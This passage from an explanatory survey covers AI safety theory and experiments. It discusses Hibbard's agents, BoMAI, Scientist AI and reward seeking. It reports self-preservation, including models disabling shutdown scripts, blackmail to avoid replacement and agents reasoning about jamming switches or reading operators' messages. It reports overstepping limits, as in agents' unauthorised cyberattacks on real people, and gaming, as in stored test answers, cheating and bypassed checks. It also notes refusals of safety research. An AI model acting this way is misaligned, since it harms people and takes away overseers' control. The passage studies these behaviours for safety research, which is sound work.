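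A small change to Hibbard's second example brings back an unintended instrumental action. The agent has to predict a variable that changes to a random value every four steps, and by Hibbard's calculation it guesses correctly 87.5% of the time. Suppose it could give up one guess to jam the source of the random values, so that the variable never changed again. It would then guess correctly at every step, an average gain of 0.125 per step, and after more than seven further steps it would have gained more than it gave up. Its model would be accurate throughout, so this is not self-delusion. If people needed the variable to keep changing, the jamming would harm them even though the agent had passed Hibbard's test.

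### Protecting and extending observation

The remedy may also give the agent new reasons to control its surroundings. An agent that uses observations to improve its decisions has reason to keep its sensors working. Hibbard noted that an agent of his design may also have reason to extend what it can observe.

The strength of this motive depends on what the agent can do with the information. Suppose that at the start of each ten-step shift, there is a 30% chance that the widget machine is out of alignment. If it is, it makes only scrap until the agent spends a step realigning it. An agent with a camera realigns the machine only when necessary, and makes 9.7 widgets per shift on average. Without a camera, the agent does best to realign the machine every shift, and makes 9.

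Now suppose someone will cover the camera unless the agent spends a step protecting it. Protecting the camera lowers expected output from 9 to 8.7 over one shift but raises it from 18 to 18.4 over two, so the agent does it only in the two-shift case. An agent with a long-term task has more reason to guard its sensors, and may treat a person who covers a camera for privacy as a threat.

An agent may also seek information that people would rather keep private. If the factory agent could read the operators' messages and learn whether they planned to switch it off, it would disable the switch only when necessary. Its expected output would rise from 9 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. A penalty meant to protect the switch can strengthen this incentive to spy. With a penalty of 2 for disabling the switch, reading the messages would raise the agent's expected utility from 7.5 to 8.5, a gain of 1 instead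 of 0.5.

Hibbard gives the example of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which learns by reading lips that the crew plan to turn it off. He expects capable agents to seek information even when others consider it secret, and to hide their own plans if their aims conflict with other people's. Such agents may add cameras, improve existing sensors and acquire more computing power to interpret what they observe.

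A reward maximiser that can't yet control its reward shares these motives with model-based agents, since it also benefits from knowing how the factory works. But once it has rewired the counter, it only needs information about threats to the counter or to itself, whereas the model-based agent still needs to know about the machine. Protecting accurate observations is usually better than faking them, but designers would have to give the agent a reason to respect the people it observes.

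### Two motives for survival

A reward maximiser that has rewired its counter behaves much like the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code intact. A model-based agent also tries to survive, but it does so to keep making widgets. In the factory, the reward maximiser will go further to avoid shutdown because its counter registers five widgets per step even if the machine stands idle, so it loses no reward by spending every remaining step on defence. It disables the switch however small the chance of shutdown, while the model-based agent does so only if the chance is above 20%.

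Cohen's agent, which takes over its own reward signal, shows the same lack of restraint. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, it would use a lot of energy to protect its sensors, even from a threat as unlikely as a comet.

The model-based agent can have a stronger reason than the deluded agent to acquire resources for production. Each extra machine lets it make more widgets, unless its utility function sets a limit or something else becomes scarce. Once the deluded agent's counter registers its maximum, a second machine helps that agent only if the machine can serve as protection.

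Which agent has more reason to resist replacement depends on what the replacement will do. Suppose a new program takes over, and each agent compares this with continuing as before on one machine:

| What the new program does | Deluded agent's loss per step | Model-based agent's loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Makes widgets and repairs the counter | 4 | 0 |
| Stands idle and leaves the counter rewired | 0 | 1 |

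The model-based agent accepts a competent successor and would even sacrifice itself if that served its goal better. If dismantling it after step five provided parts for six more widgets, the total would rise from 10 to 11. The deluded agent would refuse because it would lose five steps of reward worth 25.

Hibbard's remedy therefore makes survival more clearly a means to a goal, though the agent may pursue that goal for a very long time. An agent whose task is to make ten widgets has no reason to survive after making the tenth. If its task is to keep those widgets in good condition, it has reason to remain able to act for as long as they exist, unless something else will look after them equally well.

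## Learning what people value before acting

The penalties in the widget factory could fail because the designers had to allow for every combination of actions. Hibbard would rather base the utility function on human values, so that an agent gains nothing from actions that most people would hate. But people describe their own values badly. In his book, Hibbard cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many explained why they preferred it.

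Hibbard compares learning human values to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs that followed linguists' rules. He expects statistical learning to work better for values too. But only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, and a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he proposed solving this with two agents. The first learns a model of the world and the people in it but never acts, and the second uses that model to decide what to do.

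### An agent that only fits a model

The first agent receives a finished history h₀ and reports the program q with the highest P(h₀ | q) × 4^−|q|. It searches for q the way any of Hibbard's agents searches for its environment model, but without the planning that normally follows. A history without actions would show little about how the world responds to them, so other AI systems, which Hibbard calls surrogates, act in its place. The surrogates have human-level ability, work independently of the first agent and of one another, and talk with people. The designers decide how long the surrogates act before the first agent makes its report.

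Hibbard's Proposition 2 states that the first agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental action. The proof has four steps:

1. The agent maximises only P(h₀ | q) × 4^−|q|, which depends on nothing except the history and the program.
2. The history is complete before the agent computes its report, so the report can't change it.
3. The agent therefore can't raise its score by reporting anything other than the best program.
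4. The agent makes no predictions, so it can't choose a report for its effects, even if the history shows how people plan to use it.

Hibbard admits that the result may seem obvious, but thinks it is worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle. The widget agent disabled its switch because it compared the futures each choice would lead to. The first agent compares only programs, and nothing that happens to it later affects how well a program fits a finished history.

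### What the proof leaves out

The proof does not cover the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes are safe, so his design needs safe AI of human ability before it can produce anything more powerful. In his book, each surrogate talks to only one person, so that none learns how society as a whole works. This limits the harm a surrogate could do, though it could still mislead the person it talks to. This limit also means that the history contains no actions by anything more capable than a human, yet the second agent will use the model to predict the results of much more ambitious actions.

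The report will also have effects, whether or not the agent considers them. People will use it to build a powerful second agent, so an honest error in the model could be disastrous. Agents could also develop hidden motives again if designers selected them by the accuracy of their published predictions. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability of 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it publishes 99%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Designers who kept the agent with the smallest errors would favour one that causes bank runs. Hibbard's first agent avoids this because its score depends only on events before its report.

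Finally, the proof treats the search as pure mathematics, but a real computer stores the history in physical memory. A machine that could overwrite this memory could get a much higher score by replacing the history with a string of zeros, which a very short program explains perfectly. Hibbard's agent has no such action available and does no planning that could discover one. But nobody could run his exhaustive search, and a practical substitute might plan how to use its time and processors. Hibbard points out that agents that account for their limited resources will try to get more, and agents that account for their vulnerability will protect themselves. Designers would therefore have to show that their search program does no such planning.

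### Modelled people as judges

The second agent acts in the world and plans with the usual recursion. Its utility comes from the people in the first agent's model. It values a possible future in four steps:

1. It uses the model to predict a sequence z′ of hidden states that the future might involve.
2. It takes a modelled person d, as that person was at the start, and lets them explore the sights and sounds of the world at the end of z′. The modelled person then rates that world between 0 and 1.
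3. The model is partly random, so the same person may give different ratings. The agent averages them, weighting each rating by its probability.
4. It combines the ratings of everyone on a list of people, and then averages over the possible sequences z′, as any model-based utility function does.

For young children, the agent asks the modelled parents or guardians. Modelled people can judge far more futures than real people could, including ones that nobody would think to mention when describing their values in writing. The designers also don't need to find where the model represents a person's values, because the agent can ask the modelled person through the same channel that the surrogates used to talk to the real one.

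This avoids part of the problem of matching a goal to a learned model, but the modelled people still judge a future by what they can see and hear. They might give a high rating to a future full of convincing fakes unless they thought to check.

In a simpler version of the design, the people living in each future would rate it themselves. Hibbard saw that the agent might then alter the people. If a helpful plan would lead them to rate their lives at 0.7, but brain surgery would make them rate any life at 1, the agent would choose the surgery. His first proposal, in 2001, had a similar flaw, because it rewarded machines for signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and body language.

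Hibbard's solution is to use ratings from people as they were at the start. If they rate the future with the surgery 0.1, the agent chooses the helpful plan. He writes this as a utility function with three arguments, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′). The agent learned its model from the history hₘ, and people as they were at the end of hₓ rate the future h′. The flawed version sets hₓ = h′. The corrected version sets hₓ = hₘ, so nothing the agent does later can change the standard by which it judges its plans.

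### Whose ratings count, and how much

The designers fix the list of people when they create the second agent. If the average included new people, the agent could raise it by creating people who are easy to please. For example, if ten people give an average rating of 0.6, adding ninety who rate everything at 1 would raise the average to 0.96 without helping any of the original ten.

Deaths pose the opposite problem. If three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, and it would rise to 0.9 if the third person died and dropped off the list. Hibbard therefore keeps dead people on the list with a rating of 0, so this death would lower the average to 0.6.

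A simple average also takes no account of who gains. Hibbard considers an alternative based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, in which the agent would maximise the lowest rating. But the agent would then help only the least contented person, and if nothing could satisfy that person, it would have no reason to help anyone. He settles on a compromise:

u = Σ f(u_d) / |D|, where the sum runs over the people d on the list D

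Here u_d is a person's rating, and f is a concave function, so it rises more and more slowly as the rating increases. If f(x) = ln(1 + x), raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.087 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.051. Even raising a rating from 0.85 to 1.0 adds just 0.078, so the agent would still choose to help the first person, although that person's rating rises by less.

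How well this protects minorities depends on f. With ln(1 + x), a small gain to the worst off counts at most twice as much as the same gain to the best off. Suppose an action would raise 90% of people from 0.5 to 0.6 and reduce the other 10% from 0.5 to 0. The gains add 0.058 to the average and the losses subtract 0.041, so the agent would take the action. With a more sharply curved function, such as ln(1 + 100x) scaled to stay below 1, the losses would count for more than twice as much as the gains. The majority might also prevent the action by giving low ratings to a future in which others suffer, but Hibbard acknowledges that relying on this is risky, since the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

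### Whether the design rules out extinction

Hibbard argues that with the second agent, "no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction." He reasons that every sane person would rate human extinction close to the minimum, so the utility function does too, and the agent acts only to increase utility. He does not prove that the agent avoids every unintended behaviour.

This is convincing if the agent knows that an action would soon cause extinction and has a better alternative. But the agent maximises expected utility, so it will accept a risk of extinction for a large enough gain. Suppose people rate the world at 0.6, and a project would either raise this to 0.9 permanently or kill everyone. With a simple average, the agent goes ahead if the risk of extinction is below one third, because 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. With ln(1 + x), it still accepts a risk of up to 27%.

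Few people would take that gamble, however they had rated the two worlds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles, but Hibbard's agent asks people only to rate single outcomes. Designers could ask the modelled people about gambles instead, but people's answers might be inconsistent, and Hibbard admits that human values don't meet the theorem's conditions.

The agent also gives less weight to the distant future. Hibbard recommends a discount γ close to 1 for this reason, but even γ = 0.99 per year would not prevent every disaster. If people rate the world at 0.60 forever, the discounted total is 60. An action that raises the rating to 0.61 for 500 years and then causes extinction gives a total of 60.6, so the agent takes it. The agent also can't avoid an extinction that its model fails to predict.

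Another weakness is that the modelled people explore each future only briefly and don't live in it. Hibbard thinks they would still rate catastrophic futures low, which is likely if the catastrophe is easy to see. But they might overlook slower harms, such as loneliness or a growing dependence on machines.

Human values will also change, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines kept serving our old ones. He asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His second agent therefore relearns its model and redefines its utility function from time to time. The people already on the list decide whom to add.

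Hibbard's proof that an agent won't change its own utility function doesn't apply here, because the agent doesn't choose these changes. An agent that foresaw them would have a reason to prevent them, as it would with other updates to its utility function, and it could do so by stopping people's values from changing. The three-argument function removes the motive to make people easier to please, but not the motive to keep their values fixed.

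The second agent may still seek survival and resources, since both would help it bring about futures that people rate highly, and only those ratings limit how far it will pursue either.

### Russell's uncertain machine

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard welcomes the book as a vindication of his own ideas in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019).

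This uncertainty weakens a machine's incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth +5 to people and a 30% chance of being worth −5. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, and a person who knows which case is true stops the plan when it is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working.

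The machine again has a reason to disable the switch if it rates its own judgement as more reliable than the person's. In this example, it does better without the switch if the person decides wrongly more than 30% of the time. If the machine became 95% sure that its plan was good, it would disable the switch if the person was wrong more than 5% of the time. The protection therefore weakens as the machine becomes more confident. The machine also has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and people often make mistakes.

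Hibbard's second agent has less of this protection because it chooses a model of human values before it acts. Russell advises giving some probability to every logically possible preference. Hibbard writes that his agent does this "using Bayesian logic", but the agent keeps only the most probable program and gives no weight to any preference that this program rules out.

### An agent in a sealed room

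A different approach keeps the reward signal but makes power over the outside world useless for increasing it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also enters its rewards. BoMAI works in episodes and maximises only the reward for the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, so nothing it causes there can increase that episode's reward.

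For this to work, BoMAI also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. It might instead learn a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which someone could change after the door opens. Both models fit its experience if nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore multiply a model's prior probability by a factor β, below 1, for each unit of memory it uses to simulate events during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory. If β is 0.1, a model that needs 20 more units starts out 10^20 times less probable.

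The BoMAI paper proves that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world approaches 1. The proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory. As evidence, the paper reports that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because those programs were not modelling a room and the world outside it.

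If the assumption holds, the design eventually removes the motives to gain resources outside the room and to survive beyond the current episode. But BoMAI can't act in the world directly, no computer could run it, and the guarantee applies only in the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door stops its rewards.

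BoMAI still has a motive to manipulate its operator, because it earns reward for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people could ask it in later episodes for the best arguments against its earlier proposals. BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could avoid the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room.

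### Scientist AI

The closest modern counterpart to Hibbard's first agent is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed as a safer alternative to AI agents. Yoshua Bengio leads research on Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he founded that year. The system's main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that statements about the world are true, given a fixed set of data.

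*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Developers also may not choose between versions by how accurate their predictions proved after release, which rules out the selection that favoured bank runs. Unlike Hibbard's first agent, which makes no predictions, the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training gives it no reason to choose answers for those effects. If several forecasts would each prove accurate once published, separate code chooses between them using rules that people can inspect.

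The training data contain many statements by people with their own goals, which a system could learn to imitate. The data are therefore labelled to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and the Predictor treats people's claims as evidence to explain. Bengio and colleagues specify what this labelling must achieve but don't yet provide a complete method.

They also address a gap in Hibbard's proof, which assumed a perfect search. Real training is imperfect and might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They bound this probability as follows:

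P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they would score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase this share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many answers. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but neither R nor C has been measured. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

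If its assumptions hold, Scientist AI leaves the Predictor without motives to survive, acquire resources or tamper with its reward, but the Predictor can't carry out tasks by itself. LawZero plans to use it first as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions if they seem too likely to cause harm. The other AI would keep its own motives, and a capable one might try to evade the guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system with independent checks. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said he believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, or ready in time.

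LawZero is still developing the system. Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

Tests of other predictive guardrails suggest that this will be difficult. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents based on seven language models in two test environments. Giving predictions more influence over the agents' decisions did not steadily make the agents safer, could reduce the number of tasks they completed, and greatly increased the computation required. Predictions about safety were much less reliable over longer periods, which matters because an agent may gather resources or weaken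 its off switch many steps before it does any visible harm.

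## What trained AI systems do

The agents in the arguments so far choose their actions by calculating expected utility, but trained AI systems rarely work that way. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. This adjusts the model's internal settings to make rewarded behavior more likely. After training, the model usually receives no reward, and nobody can look up its utility function in its code. Whether it would tamper with a reward signal, resist shutdown or gather resources depends on what it learned, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

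### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training with reward does not generally produce an agent whose goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without reward. An example is the mail robot that fakes its sensor readings.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is presumably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens its tendency to act on those. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but nothing has yet trained it to pursue button presses as a goal. It even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. For the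 same reason, a current-utility agent refuses to rewrite its goal.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours an interest in the goal or in red objects as much as an interest in reward.

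Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores every possibility. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent that never tries tampering may never learn how much reward tampering yields.

Turner's argument mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without an environment model. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, and he had not yet analysed language models that go through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. That omission has become important because these models have already read about rewards and graders, so from the start of reinforcement learning they may consider what a grader will reward. If doing so earns more reward, training will strengthen the habit.

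Turner's critics also dispute how many algorithms his argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that uses a learned model to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, since it pursues reward by design.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why training may not settle the matter. Several motives can produce behaviour that earns high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of them:

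- The system may seek reward, or something closely tied to it, such as having its behaviour carried over into the released model.
- It may have some other long-term goal, and behave well in training to gain the influence it needs to pursue that goal later.
- It may have a patchwork of habits and narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward.

All three systems would do equally well in training, so good results there can't distinguish them. They would behave differently if tampering became possible or if they expected nobody to grade them.

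### Tests for reward seeking

The most direct test so far varies what a model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example that supports Turner. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. To test whether a language model seeks reward, the paper uses training documents to give it contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If the model's behaviour follows those beliefs, expected reward is influencing what it does.

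Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward seeking during training. The resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will earn more reward. The study is better evidence than a model's own explanation of its behaviour, because the researchers changed what the model believed would earn reward and measured the effect. It counts against a confident prediction that trained systems will never seek reward. But a model might try to please a grader as an end in itself or to avoid retraining, and either motive could produce the same result. Pleasing a grader also differs from tampering with one. Hutter's robot, for example, could earn reward by doing its lessons or by threatening its teacher.

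Researchers have also looked for reward seeking in the text that models write as they reason. In March 2026, OpenAI described "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone may be testing or grading it. By the end of one period of capabilities training, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. A model could also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded it for following every instruction.

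*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is sceptical of these transcripts. It quotes the OpenAI researchers' own statements that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking remained very low over the same period of training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that nearly any question that touched on reward led the model to speculate at length about what its developers wanted it to think they wanted, which "permits nearly any interpretation". Transcripts like these show that models can reason about reward, but they are weak evidence about whether reward is the models' ultimate goal.

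*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models on varied coding and non-coding tasks and found that all of them sometimes met a task's literal requirements in unintended ways. Grok 4 did this most often and Claude models least often, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. In a typical case, a model writes a program that stores a test's expected answers instead of calculating them. As with the delusion box, the score no longer measures what the designers wanted, but this is not reward tampering in the same sense because the program leaves the scoring mechanism intact.

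Learning to cheat can also make a model misbehave in other settings. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, among other misconduct. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. One explanation is that the model learned a general tendency to misbehave when its training presented cheating as wrong. An instrumental motive explains the result less well, because permission to cheat would not make sabotage any less useful.

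### Unauthorised actions in a security test

The clearest recent case of AI agents using harmful means to pursue an assigned goal comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute gave seven models a hard cybersecurity task on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were turned off. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

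Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of 35 runs. These rates come from one unusual test, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way in ordinary use.

UK AISI concludes that the agents acted this way to complete their task. If so, these were unintended instrumental actions, and some amounted to resource acquisition, since the agents sought influence over people and access to systems outside the test. The actions don't show self-preservation, and no agent tried to break out of the secure environment that separated it from the institute's other systems.

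The institute considered other contributing causes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded them in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way, because the institute had not expected models with safety training to need such an instruction.

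An agent might also have thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Confusion about the test therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accordingly treats it as a failure of alignment as well as security.

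The incident fits the instrumental account better than most laboratory examples do, because the agents' actions served a task they were visibly trying to complete. But it doesn't show that Mythos 5 maximises any utility function. A system that pursues its current task too hard, and gives too little weight to people outside that task, would behave in much the same way.

### Resistance to shutdown

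Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, designed a test that gives a model a choice much like the mail robot's choice about its off switch. The model has to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it is told that requesting the next problem will run a script that shuts it down. It can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or it can sabotage the script.

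In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade told models in advance to allow the shutdown, using increasingly forceful wording. The strongest version gave this instruction priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed.

The later journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their task. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instruction. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from a developer) than in the user's message.

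*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist even when doing so leads to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim, but the second needs further argument.

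In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, researchers rebuilt the test and varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran 1,000 episodes for each version, and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down:

| Instructions or situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
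| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

In many of the 93% of episodes without compliance in the first row, the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work, rather than commit sabotage. The last three versions also produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well when Google DeepMind tried them, which suggests that small differences in wording explain much of the disagreement.

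Perfect compliance in 1,000 episodes does not prove that the model will always comply. A model that resisted in 0.3% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 without resisting. But the researchers told the model that they would wipe and replace it, which should have revealed any strong preference for survival, and it still complied.

The researchers attribute the original resistance to conflicting instructions, since the same user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In some episodes, the model may also have misunderstood the test and treated getting around the shutdown as the puzzle it was supposed to solve. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of its failures to comply without an advance instruction, and in 89% of its failures with one.

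One reader of the post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the instrumental reasoning that people have worried about, even if a clear instruction can override it. A defender of the analysis replied that this narrow reasoning differs from a general tendency to survive that training might produce across many tasks. The first reader is right that an instrumental motive doesn't require a desire to survive for its own sake. Where Gemini understood the conflict and tried to protect its unfinished work, the case fits the theory. But the experiment gives little evidence of a broader tendency, and the full compliance after the task was finished suggests that the motive was to complete the task rather than to survive.

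### Blackmail and sabotage

Anthropic's 2025 work on "agentic misalignment" drew attention to tests in which a model learns that people plan to replace it and can blackmail someone to prevent this. If the model blackmails someone to survive, the blackmail is an instrumental action and the leverage it gains is a resource. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a follow-up that weakens the survival explanation. The original prompt asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When that line was removed, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

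A different analysis found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it chose blackmail. This weakens the case that the model was motivated by survival, though the remaining 18% is still unexplained. A prompt that directs the model's attention to its future may give it the goal the test is supposed to detect.

Sabotaging safety research could also be a sign of self-preservation, since such research could make future models easier to correct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models and found no confirmed sabotage, but some Claude models refused to help with certain safety research, including work to reduce self-preservation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Anthropic later investigated similar refusals and found that the model may have mistaken the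 requests for attempts to get around its safeguards.

Researchers can test a suspected motive by varying how much the agent would gain from the action. In one experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code, but existing errors blocked its work. It could fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check, and it bypassed the check 13% of the time. This rate fell steadily when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if the model was avoiding the work. If it knew that its developers would object, it might have tried to hide what it had done. But when it could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it didn't choose the narrower review more often after cheating.

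Shutdown experiments could use the same approach. The widget agent disables its switch only if the chance of shutdown is high enough to justify the lost production. If a language model resists shutdown for instrumental reasons, its resistance should depend on how much of its task remains and how much progress it would lose by resisting. The comparison between finished and unfinished tasks is a first step, but it varies only the amount of work remaining.

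### Testing the remedy in small simulated worlds

Experiments on the remedy are much rarer than experiments on the problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) states that earlier work on current-utility agents included no practical evaluation. Its method, MCVL, applies the current-utility idea to learning. The agent treats each new experience as a possible change to itself and checks whether its current values favour that change.

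The agent first trains on data without reward hacking. From this it learns a reward model R, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function Q, which predicts the discounted total of all later rewards. It scores a simulated sequence of n steps with

G = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ

The subscripts mark the time steps. When the agent receives a reward that differs enough from what its reward model predicts, it does the following:

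1. It makes two copies of its learner and trains each for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It simulates the policies that the two copies have learned, and scores both with its present R and Q.
3. If the policy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience and restarts the episode. Otherwise, it keeps the experience and learns from it.

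Suppose a card falls in front of the mail robot's sensor and produces an unexpectedly large reward. A copy of the robot that ignores this experience will deliver nine letters in the next ten steps. A copy that learns from it will spend most of its time holding up the card and deliver only two. The robot's present reward model assigns reward to deliveries and none to holding up cards, so the copies score 9 and 2, ignoring discounting. The robot therefore discards the experience, although learning from it would have increased the reward it received.

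The method depends on accurate scores. If each score is within ε of the true value, the method always rejects an experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With an ε of 1 letter, the robot could accept a change that lowers its true performance by up to two letters, because one score may be too high and the other too low. The guarantee covers one decision at a time and does not ensure that ε is small.

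Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, ten times each. In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives it 5 extra points whenever it moves the box the wrong way. In one robot task, high speed and hard contact with the ground set off a faulty sensor that adds reward. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faults, while MCVL agents did not and performed about as well as agents that trained on the true reward.

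Another defence penalises an agent for moving away from a policy known to be safe. In a grid world with rocks and diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found no penalty that favoured the best honest policy over both the safe policy and the cheating one. Penalties strong enough to prevent cheating also kept the agent from improving on the safe policy.

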